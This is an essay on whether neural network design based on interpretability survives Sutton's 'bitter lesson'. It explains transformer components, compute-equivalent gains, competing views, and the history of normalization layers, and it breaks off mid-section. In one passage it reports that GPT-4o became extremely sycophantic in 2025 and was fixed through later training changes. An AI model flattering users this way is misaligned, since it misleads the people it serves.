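# Can Design Based on Understanding Neural Networks Survive the Bitter Lesson?

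## The bitter lesson and the parts of a transformer

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that in artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain. Its examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about how trained neural networks work inside, and they have changed some designs because of what they found. This understanding-driven design also uses human knowledge, so the bitter lesson may apply to it too. If it does, fixes found by studying today's networks should matter less and less as computing budgets grow. Some researchers already apply the lesson to the study of networks' internals. Whether it applies also matters for AI safety, because several proposals for aligning AI systems depend on that study.

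### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years a research project lasts, the available computation looks roughly fixed, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in knowledge of the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

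Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and they took the result badly. They said that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. A similar shift happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game, but that effort proved useless or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning was also important in Go. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is for the player.

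In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from data. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed components such as edge detectors and SIFT features (descriptions of image patches).

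Sutton sees a common pattern in these histories. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it stops helping and can even hold back progress. The breakthrough then comes from people who scaled up search and learning. He emphasizes these two methods because they seem able to use any amount of computation. For example, a chess program with more computation can search deeper without anyone adding more chess knowledge.

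Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", although he says they tend to in practice. He argues that time spent on one is time lost to the other, that researchers become psychologically committed to an approach, and that human knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer take full advantage of computation. These reasons concern research habits and the methods they produce. They don't rule out knowledge that makes a method simpler or helps it use more computation.

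Sutton advises researchers to stop building our ideas about space, objects or symmetries into AI systems, because the world is endlessly complex and those ideas are too simple. He thinks they should build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can discover that complexity and represent it.

Sutton gives no rule for deciding how much built-in structure is too much, and one of his own examples of success includes some. He notes that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". A convolution slides one small filter across a whole image, so the network need not learn separately to spot the same pattern in each part of the image. This is a prior, an assumption that people build into a system before training, and specifically a domain prior, because it concerns images.

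Understanding-driven design mostly supplies a different kind of assumption, a design prior, which is about the learner. An example is "Training goes better if the numbers inside the network keep a standard size", which contains nothing about chess or grammar. The essay comes closest to addressing design priors when it warns against building in "how we think we think", but that warning is about introspection, which is different from measuring what a trained network does. The essay's four histories therefore apply to design priors only by analogy.

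Sutton does not see language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success. The Tech (2026) reports that he calls large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence and wants systems that keep learning from experience after deployment. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he also rejected the idea that imitating human text gives a model a good prior for such learning. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) raises a different objection. In games, a program can generate as many positions as needed, but a language model has to get its facts from people, since human knowledge is a large part of what it models. Both disputes are about what a network should learn from, while understanding-driven design addresses a separate question, the architecture that does the learning.

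### One token's path through a transformer

That architecture is nearly always a transformer. It takes text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which ends before the reader can tell whether "it" is the chicken (too tired) or the road (too wide). We can follow the last token, "it", through a network with the dimensions of the original 2017 transformer.

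The network stores a table with one row of 512 numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "it" is that token's embedding, and it is the same wherever the token appears. Because the embedding contains no information about position, the 2017 design added a second vector, made from sines and cosines of the position. Many current models instead use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates some of the vectors inside attention by angles proportional to position.

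Attention brings in the context. The network multiplies the vector for "it" by three learned matrices and gets a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It does the same for every earlier token. Then, for the token at position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

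The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of "it" matches the key of another token. Dividing by the square root of the vector length keeps the scores from growing large enough to cause numerical problems. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose "chicken" and "road" each score 2, "cross" scores 0, and the other tokens score so low that they have a negligible effect. The weights are then about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, so it holds information about both the chicken and the road.

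This whole calculation is one attention head. The 2017 transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. Joined end to end, their outputs make 512 numbers again. One more matrix mixes these numbers, and the network adds the result to the vector it started from.

That addition is central to the design. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and information stays there until a later layer cancels it. In the paper's account, an attention head moves information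 from one token's stream to another's. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and a separate pair of matrices determines what information the head moves.

The feed-forward layer comes after attention. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies a simple nonlinear function (the 2017 version set negative numbers to zero), and shrinks the result back to 512. It uses the same weights at every position and takes no input from other tokens. Its output also goes into the stream.

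Normalization keeps all this adding under control. LayerNorm takes a token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, usually followed by a learned scale. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, write one block of their model, released with its full training record, in two lines:

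$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x))$$
$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Here $x$ is the incoming stream and MLP is the feed-forward layer. The normalization applies only to the copy of the stream that enters each layer, not to the stream itself.

Large models stack from a dozen to a hundred or so of these blocks. Jurafsky and Martin explain that by the last block, the vector that began as a representation of "it" usually represents the next token. The network normalizes this vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, often the transposed embedding table, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and "was" should get a high one.

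The transformer's overall design has changed little since 2017. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar recent models still are to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A comparison of the original transformer with Donaghy and colleagues' model shows that the changes are in the parts.

| Part | Transformer of 2017 | OPEN-1B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Sine and cosine vectors added at the input | RoPE inside attention |
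| Attention heads | 8, each with its own keys and values | 16 query heads sharing 4 sets of keys and values |
| Attention range | All the text a layer may use | Last 512 tokens in most layers, all earlier text in the others |
| Normalization | LayerNorm after each layer | RMSNorm before each layer, and also on embeddings, queries and keys |
| Feed-forward function | Negative numbers set to zero | SwiGLU, in which one set of numbers scales another |

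One small choice in that model is an example of design based on understanding. Many models normalize queries and keys and then multiply them by learned scales. Donaghy and colleagues found that the product of those scales could grow without limit during training, sharpening the softmax until attention collapsed onto very few tokens. They removed the scales, which required examining how these values behaved but no theory of language.

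Writing a network in a form that is easier to understand can make it less efficient to run. Elhage and colleagues made attention easier to reason about by merging matrices that programmers keep separate. The merged form is mathematically equivalent, but they call it "horribly inefficient" to run.

### What the optimizer does

The matrices above start with random values. During training, the network predicts the next token in text where that token is already known. The loss for each prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. Calculus is then used to compute the gradient, which describes how the average loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly.

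The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Adam, a common alternative, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. The optimizer is used only during training, but it can affect how good the finished model is for a given amount of computation.

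### Measuring whether an improvement lasts

Testing the bitter lesson on parts like these requires expressing an improvement in terms of computation. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a function of compute. If the old method trains with compute $C$, counted in arithmetic operations, and the new method reaches the same performance with compute $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. A gain of 2 means that the old method needs twice as much compute to reach the same performance. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, so the measure applies to a normalization layer, an optimizer or a whole architecture.

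The gain at larger budgets then depends on how $f$ behaves as $C$ grows. A scale-invariant gain stays about the same at every budget, while a scale-dependent gain grows or shrinks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a change that doubles efficiency at $10^{15}$ operations. At $10^{25}$, the same change might still double efficiency, or it might multiply it a thousandfold. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with an experiment at one budget.

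The arithmetic is worth doing once. As compute grows, a language model's loss falls towards a floor that no model can beat, because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as a power of compute. Say it falls as $C^{-0.05}$ for the old method and $C^{-0.06}$ for the new one, and measure compute in multiples of the budget at which the two tie. When the old method has budget $C$, the new method needs only the budget $C'$ for which

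$$(C')^{-0.06}=C^{-0.05},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C'=C^{5/6}\quad\text{and}\quad f(C)=\frac{C}{C'}=C^{1/6}.$$

If the old method is given a million times the budget at which the two methods perform equally well, the new method can match it with only a hundred thousand times that budget, a tenfold saving. A change with a constant twofold gain would instead save a factor of two at every budget.

| Old method's compute, relative to the tie | Gain from the better exponent | Constant gain |
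|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One thousand | 3.2 | 2 |
| One million | 10 | 2 |
| One trillion | 100 | 2 |

In the top row, below the tie, the method with the better exponent performs worse, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility. The exponents in the example are plausible. Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and that gap is wider than the one used here.

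Sutton describes knowledge that helps early and then plateaus. In these terms, its gain starts above 1 and shrinks as budgets grow. If we swap the two exponents, so that the new method has the worse one, $f(C)$ becomes $C^{-1/5}$. The new method then cuts the computation needed tenfold at a hundred-thousandth of the tying budget, saves nothing at the tying budget, and needs more computation than the old one above it. If improvements based on understanding usually behave like this, the bitter lesson applies fully to them.

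A constant gain persists at any scale, but it is only worth a fixed multiple of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a twofold gain is equivalent to waiting about six months for budgets to grow. It saves money on every model trained, though it would not change which methods are possible in the long run.

The measure counts arithmetic, so it doesn't capture the gain from a program that does the same arithmetic in less time. It can also undervalue stability, because a training run that diverges has no final loss to compare. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RMSNorm shows only a modest gain in efficiency but makes training materially more reliable.

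## Three positions on whether understanding survives scale

Most people who have written about this take one of three positions. Some think studying networks leads to lasting, general improvements. Others expect sheer computation, or automated search over designs, to overtake whatever such study finds. A third group, in between, thinks understanding removes obstacles to learning, so its gains are real but limited. Much of the argument is about interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and some of the disagreement arises because people use the word for different kinds of work.

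### Understanding gives general, lasting improvements

Potts (2025) gives the most direct reply to the bitter lesson in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which covers objections that interpretability researchers often hear. One objection, based on Sutton, is that scaling simple systems always beats "highly customized systems that are informed by human knowledge", so improvements from interpretability will lose in the end. Potts rejects the assumption that such improvements have to be highly customized.

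The example is positional encoding. Early transformers marked each token's absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the transformer and its learned representations, identified this scheme's limitations, and found alternatives that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts thinks scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough. Potts sees in this work only "actionable characterizations of where models are succeeding and failing", with "no human priors".

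Potts has other examples too. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions back to its input, and used it to find a better classifier. Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, a family of alternatives to attention. (An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it.)

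Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, makes a bolder claim for "intentional design", its programme of using those tools to influence what a model learns from each training example. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, places the programme "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". The company says it uses extra computation inside backpropagation, the general procedure that computes gradients, rather than hard-wiring human heuristics. It also tries not to work against gradient descent. If the training data teach a concept and researchers only delete that concept's direction from the gradient, the network will find another way to represent it. This reasoning is close to Sutton's view that learning outperforms hand-imposed structure.

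Goodfire expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from this approach, which means a large compute-equivalent gain that at least doesn't shrink with scale. So far this is only an expectation, and the essay lists how the techniques' effectiveness changes with model size among the things that still need explaining.

There is better evidence for a different example, which concerns the learning rate. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, that is, as its layers handle longer vectors. Finding it by trial means training the network many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how theorists got around this. They wrote the learning rate as

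$$\eta=\eta_0\cdot\text{width}^{\,c}$$

and asked which exponents $c$ keep training both stable and useful when the network is extremely wide. The workable scalings turned out to lead to one of two outcomes. Either the network's internal features stay frozen during training, or they keep changing. Most tasks require features that change, and that settles how to scale the rate. Engineers can then find a good $\eta_0$ on a small, cheap model and reuse it on a large one. In one experiment, researchers trained transformers of several widths on the same text. Under the standard scaling the best learning rate fell as width grew, while under the new scaling it hardly moved.

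This is knowledge about learning in general, not about a particular domain such as language or chess. It also becomes more valuable with scale, because larger models would take more compute to tune directly. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory describes a limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

### Scale and search overtake it

Potts also reports the opposing view, under the heading "Analysis is overrated". Its holders see AI as engineering, where concrete results matter more than anything as vague as understanding. The moderate version is that, this early in the field's development, running messy experiments may take less effort than stopping to work out a theory. Potts replies that structural engineers would not want to do without models of wind shear. That's a fair point about mature fields, but it doesn't address where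 to put effort now.

Simon and colleagues, who want a theory, offer some support for this view. They concede that researchers discovered today's training methods largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They also report that, after much debate about whether convolutional networks or transformers were better for images, the two performed similarly once researchers matched compute, data and training recipes. If two such different architectures perform about equally well, an insight into how either one works may matter less than its discoverer hopes.

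In a 2019 online discussion, interpretability researcher Chris Olah called ordinary machine-learning practice and neural architecture search "formidable competitors" to principled design. In architecture search, a program tries many network designs and keeps the ones that score well.

Olah did think understanding ought to help. Most experiments show only whether the loss went up or down compared with a baseline, which is one or two bits of feedback. Understanding the resulting model could give far more. For example, Olah's group had found neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that detected three-dimensional curvature and all formed in one place. This suggested that adding neurons there might help the network with curved shapes. Meanwhile, someone else got much better results by adding many new layers and trying a dozen other changes.

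The remark is more persuasive because it goes against an interpretability researcher's own interests. But it describes how competitive principled design was in 2019. Olah thought the approach needed a great deal of progress to compete, but gave no reason why it never could. Olah even found the gap reassuring, because it meant interpretability would probably benefit safety before it sped up AI capabilities.

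Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, do offer a reason in principle. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network by identifying neurons and circuits that do particular jobs. They argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model might have been enough. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, where the risks often are.

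Their article in AI Frontiers backs this up with a list of disappointments:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried another dataset and the pattern vanished.
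- A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task. Their performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, as a few features that people can try to label. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

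This is good evidence against counting on complete explanations of large models. It is much weaker evidence against understanding-driven design, which doesn't need them. Donaghy and colleagues fixed their attention collapse by tracking the product of two learned scales, which didn't require knowing what most of the network was doing. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour one way of studying internals, representation engineering, which tries to strengthen or suppress patterns of activity across many neurons.

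A newer form of the argument replaces architecture search with AI systems that do research. Simon and colleagues discuss the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight of AI will require a theory people can read. The last point would hold even if AI systems did all the research, but it is a reason to want understanding for control, not a reason to think that designs based on human understanding will stay ahead.

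One can hold this position without believing that scale is all anyone needs. Rogers separates this "hard" reading of Sutton from a "soft" one that keeps only the historical claim, and doubts that many language researchers are committed to the hard reading. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, in which new ideas would matter more again. New ideas can come from trial and error, though, so this prediction doesn't favour interpretability in particular.

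### Understanding removes obstacles to learning

On the third view, a network with enough data and compute will learn most of what is useful unless something prevents it. For example, activations may grow until training diverges, or attention may collapse onto a few tokens. Researchers study the network to find the obstacle, then remove it without specifying what the network should learn.

A simple calculation shows why gains of this kind are bounded. Suppose that an obstacle wastes a share $w$ of the training budget. Removing it completely gives a compute-equivalent gain of

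$$f=\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

If instability wastes 30% of the budget, a perfect fix multiplies the useful part of the budget by about 1.43, and no further insight into instability can add to that. The gain can still grow with scale if the obstacle gets worse with scale. If larger runs waste 60%, the same fix multiplies the useful part by 2.5. This view is therefore compatible with a gain that grows with scale, but not with one that keeps growing after the obstacle is gone.

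Sutton's own recent work fits this description well. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes an algorithm called continual backprop. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and Sutton says that the variety this provides "gets used up" as training goes on, which is a serious problem for a network that should keep learning. His algorithm therefore keeps adding units with fresh random weights, and ordinary training then tests which of them are useful. The algorithm changes the learner based on a diagnosis of what happens inside the network, and it contains no knowledge of any task.

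A bounded gain can still decide who wins for a long time. In his notes replying to *The Bitter Lesson*, the scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, was a hybrid. It searched about 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert chess knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

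AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned chess without hand-made features. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He objects that "ultimately", in Sutton's claim about which methods are ultimately most effective, could mean in five years or in a hundred. Anyone who says an improvement will or won't last should therefore give a timescale, or better, a range of computing budgets.

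### Is knowledge of the learner exempt?

Potts's defence depends on the difference between domain priors, which Sutton warns against, and design priors, which reflect knowledge of the learner. A better positional encoding or learning rate seems to be a design prior. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) supports the distinction, though it is about scientists who hope to extract biology from models trained on proteins. It criticizes interpretability for interpreting the model and not the world. Although this is a limitation for those scientists, it helps Potts's argument because it suggests that interpretability produces a kind of knowledge that Sutton never attacked.

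Sutton's comments to Sequoia Capital in 2026 support this view. He said that the lesson doesn't rule out sophisticated methods, and that researchers should look for "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation".

Sutton still welcomes better learning systems, but he has extended the lesson to cover training data. As Rogers notes, the 2019 essay was about the knowledge of the researchers who build the systems, and it left training data out. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton left open whether language models fit the lesson, because they exploit huge amounts of computation but also absorb a great deal of what people know. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. By 2026 he had decided that they are both a positive and a negative example,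 because they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but the finite supply of human text will eventually hold them back.

So Potts is right that the lesson doesn't automatically defeat improvements based on interpretability, but that doesn't mean they will last. Domain knowledge loses because, with enough computation, the machine can find something better for itself. The same could happen to knowledge of the learner wherever the learner's settings can themselves be learned. A carefully chosen learning rate, or step size, is knowledge of this kind, and Sutton is already trying to have the machine learn it instead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes a design in which the system learns a separate step size for each weight.

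It is more useful to ask whether the system could have found a particular insight unaided with more compute. A network whose training diverges stops learning, so it can't learn to keep its activations at a sensible size, and the designer has to supply what training alone couldn't. But a network might learn a good way to represent position from data, in which case the designer has only reduced how much it has to learn.

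The distinction between domain and learner is also unclear. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes an experiment on some of the transformer's most neutral-looking parts, the softmax and the simple nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. The researchers replaced them with flexible curves optimized separately for each dataset. When they moved the resulting architectures between tasks, they found them to be quite task-specific. The best replacement for the softmax depended on what the network was learning, even though a softmax appears to contain no assumptions about any subject. Induction heads raise a similar problem. They are useful because text repeats itself, so a design that makes copying easier also builds in a fact about text.

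Linguists have run into the same difficulty. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about what language models can contribute to linguistics, answers two critics, Rawski and Heinz, who doubt that constraints on learning can be called domain-general or domain-specific. It replies that if "domain-specific" just means "dependent on the architecture", every learner is trivially domain-specific and the term is no longer useful.

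The same goes for the bitter lesson. If "human knowledge" covers everything researchers know about learning, the lesson also counts against continual backprop, which Sutton obviously doesn't intend. If it covers only knowledge of the task, the lesson doesn't apply to most changes to a transformer. Either way, the essay can't settle whether these changes last, so researchers have to measure them.

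### What counts as understanding

Potts says that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and defines interpretability broadly enough to include "free-form, ad hoc analyses" that draw on intuition and experiment. On that definition, an engineer who plots activations to find out why a training run failed is doing interpretability. This makes the claim that interpretability drives progress very hard to deny, but also less interesting, since much of what other people call trial and error would count as support. A stricter and more informative standard would credit understanding when researchers measured something inside a network and the measurement led them to the change.

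Mechanistic interpretability has achieved less by this standard. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how networks develop during training, says that most mechanistic work still only describes the computations a model performs, without explaining why they developed or how to produce them on purpose. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, mentions some early successes, such as using attention patterns to help design rewards for reinforcement learning. But it still calls moving from passive understanding to active application a "next step".

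Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own mathematical study of training to physics. Their best practical success, learning-rate transfer, comes from the mathematical study. Potts's example of attention also rests on work other than circuit analysis, namely the study of outlier values and of attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention but contribute little content. So Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right about circuits even if Potts is right about broader analysis.

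The bitter lesson seems to apply quite directly to one area of interpretability, building networks to be readable from the start, for example by forcing decisions to pass through concepts that people have named. Those concepts are domain knowledge in Sutton's sense. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, reports that such networks typically underperform ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Their poor results shouldn't count against studying an ordinary network and then repairing a fault in it, which is a different activity.

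### What evidence can test

The three positions make different predictions about the history of particular components, and about experiments on them.

| Test | Understanding lasts | Scale and search overtake it | Understanding removes obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | The explanation | The improvement, through trial and error | A diagnosis, perhaps without a full theory |
| Does the designed form outlast learned alternatives? | Yes | No, given enough compute | Only where the obstacle prevents learning |
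| Does the compute-equivalent gain hold with scale? | It stays constant or grows | It shrinks | It can't exceed what the obstacle cost |
| Does automated search find the same things? | Rarely, or only at great expense | Yes, or it finds better ones | Often, if the obstacle shows up in the score |

Each test has a limitation. Papers tend to present the explanation before the improvement even if the work happened in the other order, so comparing the dates of separate discoveries is safer than relying on a single paper's account. A comparison with a learned alternative is fair only if both versions get the same compute. Testing for gains at scale requires measurements at several compute budgets, since an obstacle may appear only in large models. Automated search is informative only if people haven't already included the answer among the options. When a program picks RMSNorm from a list of five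 normalization layers, for example, people have already supplied the idea of normalization.

It is still unclear whether success in improving networks carries over to alignment. Potts, who is otherwise optimistic, concedes that there is no safety success story yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part.

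On the other hand, scale may be less able to replace understanding in alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in an earlier interview that alignment and values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". A model that learns to predict the world learns facts, but those facts don't determine what it should value. If Amodei is right, more compute won't replace knowledge of a model's internals in alignment the way it replaced knowledge of chess in chess programs. Researchers would still have to show that this knowledge changes what a model values, which they can't do by pointing to a lower loss.

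## Did explanation come before improvement in normalization?

In normalization, explanation sometimes came first, but it wasn't always right. Batch normalization came with an explanation that later experiments contradicted. Engineers moved normalization to a better place in the transformer before anyone had analysed why it worked better there. The clearest case of a measurement leading to a design is Dynamic Tanh, a 2025 replacement for LayerNorm, but it is still unclear whether it improves large language models.

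### What the layers compute

Suppose a batch contains $n$ examples (in a transformer, tokens), each a vector of $d$ activations, and $x_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of example $i$. Batch normalization, or BatchNorm, computes

$$y_{ik}=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k,\qquad \mu_k=\frac1n\sum_i x_{ik},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac1n\sum_i (x_{ik}-\mu_k)^2 .$$

LayerNorm has the same form, but takes the mean and variance over one token's own entries:

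$$y_{ik}=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_{ik}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k,\qquad \mu_i=\frac1d\sum_k x_{ik},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1d\sum_k (x_{ik}-\mu_i)^2 .$$

RMSNorm drops the mean and usually the offset:

$$y_{ik}=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_{ik}}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_m x_{im}^2+\epsilon}} .$$

The network learns the scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If you write the batch as a table with one row per token, BatchNorm standardizes each column and LayerNorm standardizes each row. BatchNorm's output for one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch, so after training the network switches to fixed averages.

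### A good layer with a wrong explanation

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) started from the theory that deep networks train slowly because every change to the early layers alters the distribution of inputs to the later layers, which then have to adapt. They called this internal covariate shift, and argued that fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs would reduce it. With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 14 if we ignore the compute the normalization itself adds.

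Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the theory in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by deliberately making the shift worse. They trained an image classifier with BatchNorm, adding random noise to the activations after each BatchNorm layer. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its distribution changed at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary BatchNorm, and much better than the unnormalized one. The same amount of noise prevented the unnormalized network from training at all.

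Because the mean and variance may be a poor measure of the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated. By this measure, BatchNorm often increased the shift. They argue that BatchNorm helps because it makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so a gradient remains reliable over a longer step and training can use a higher learning rate. Other ways of rescaling activations smoothed the loss about as much and worked about as well, even though they made the input distributions less stable.

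BatchNorm is therefore only partly an example of design based on understanding. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned from a plausible theory and from an older finding that networks learn faster when their inputs are standardized, but they didn't measure internal covariate shift before designing the layer to remove it. They also noted that BatchNorm makes gradients depend less on the size of the weights, which is closer to the later explanation. BatchNorm kept working after its main justification failed, so a lasting improvement doesn't prove that its inventors understood why it worked.

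### Moving normalization before each layer

The 2017 transformer uses post-norm, meaning that it normalizes the residual stream after each addition. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalizes before each layer instead. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward layer, the two arrangements are

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{l+1}=\text{LN}\big(x_l+F(x_l)\big),\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{l+1}=x_l+F\big(\text{LN}(x_l)\big).$$

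Post-norm transformers need a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from almost zero over the first few thousand steps. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that on a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with warm-up and 8.45 without.

They then analysed the gradients in a simplified transformer with freshly initialized weights. When a gradient passes backwards through LayerNorm, it shrinks in proportion to the length of the vector that LayerNorm received. In post-norm, that vector has about the same length at every depth. In pre-norm, the stream accumulates every layer's output, so its squared length grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers $L$, and the final LayerNorm shrinks the gradients by about $\sqrt L$. The bounds on the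 last layer's gradient are

$$\text{post-norm: } O\big(d\sqrt{\ln d}\,\big),\qquad \text{pre-norm: } O\big(d\sqrt{\ln d/L}\,\big).$$

Large gradients near the output make a high learning rate dangerous at the start of training, and warm-up avoids that danger. Pre-norm models shouldn't need warm-up, and in the experiments they matched post-norm's translation quality without it. They reached roughly the same quality after 9 passes through the data as post-norm did after 15.

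But before Xiong and colleagues analyzed pre-norm, several groups had proposed it in 2018 and 2019 to make deeper models easier to train. *Transformers without Tears* (2019) reports that pre-norm did as well as post-norm or slightly better on every translation task tested. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had independently noticed that pre-norm models can train without warm-up. So the improvement came first, and the analysis then explained it and gave engineers a reason to drop a tuning step.

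Other researchers soon disputed this explanation too, but engineers could use pre-norm without knowing which explanation was right. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) shows that vanishing gradients affect only the decoder of a post-norm transformer (the half that writes the translation), not the encoder (the half that reads the source text). *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a conjecture that gradients aren't the direct cause of the instability. On this account, a post-norm network's output depends more heavily on what each layer adds, so a small change to the weights changes the output more.

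### Normalizing queries and keys

The attention score between two tokens depends on how well the query and key directions match, and also on how long the two vectors are:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

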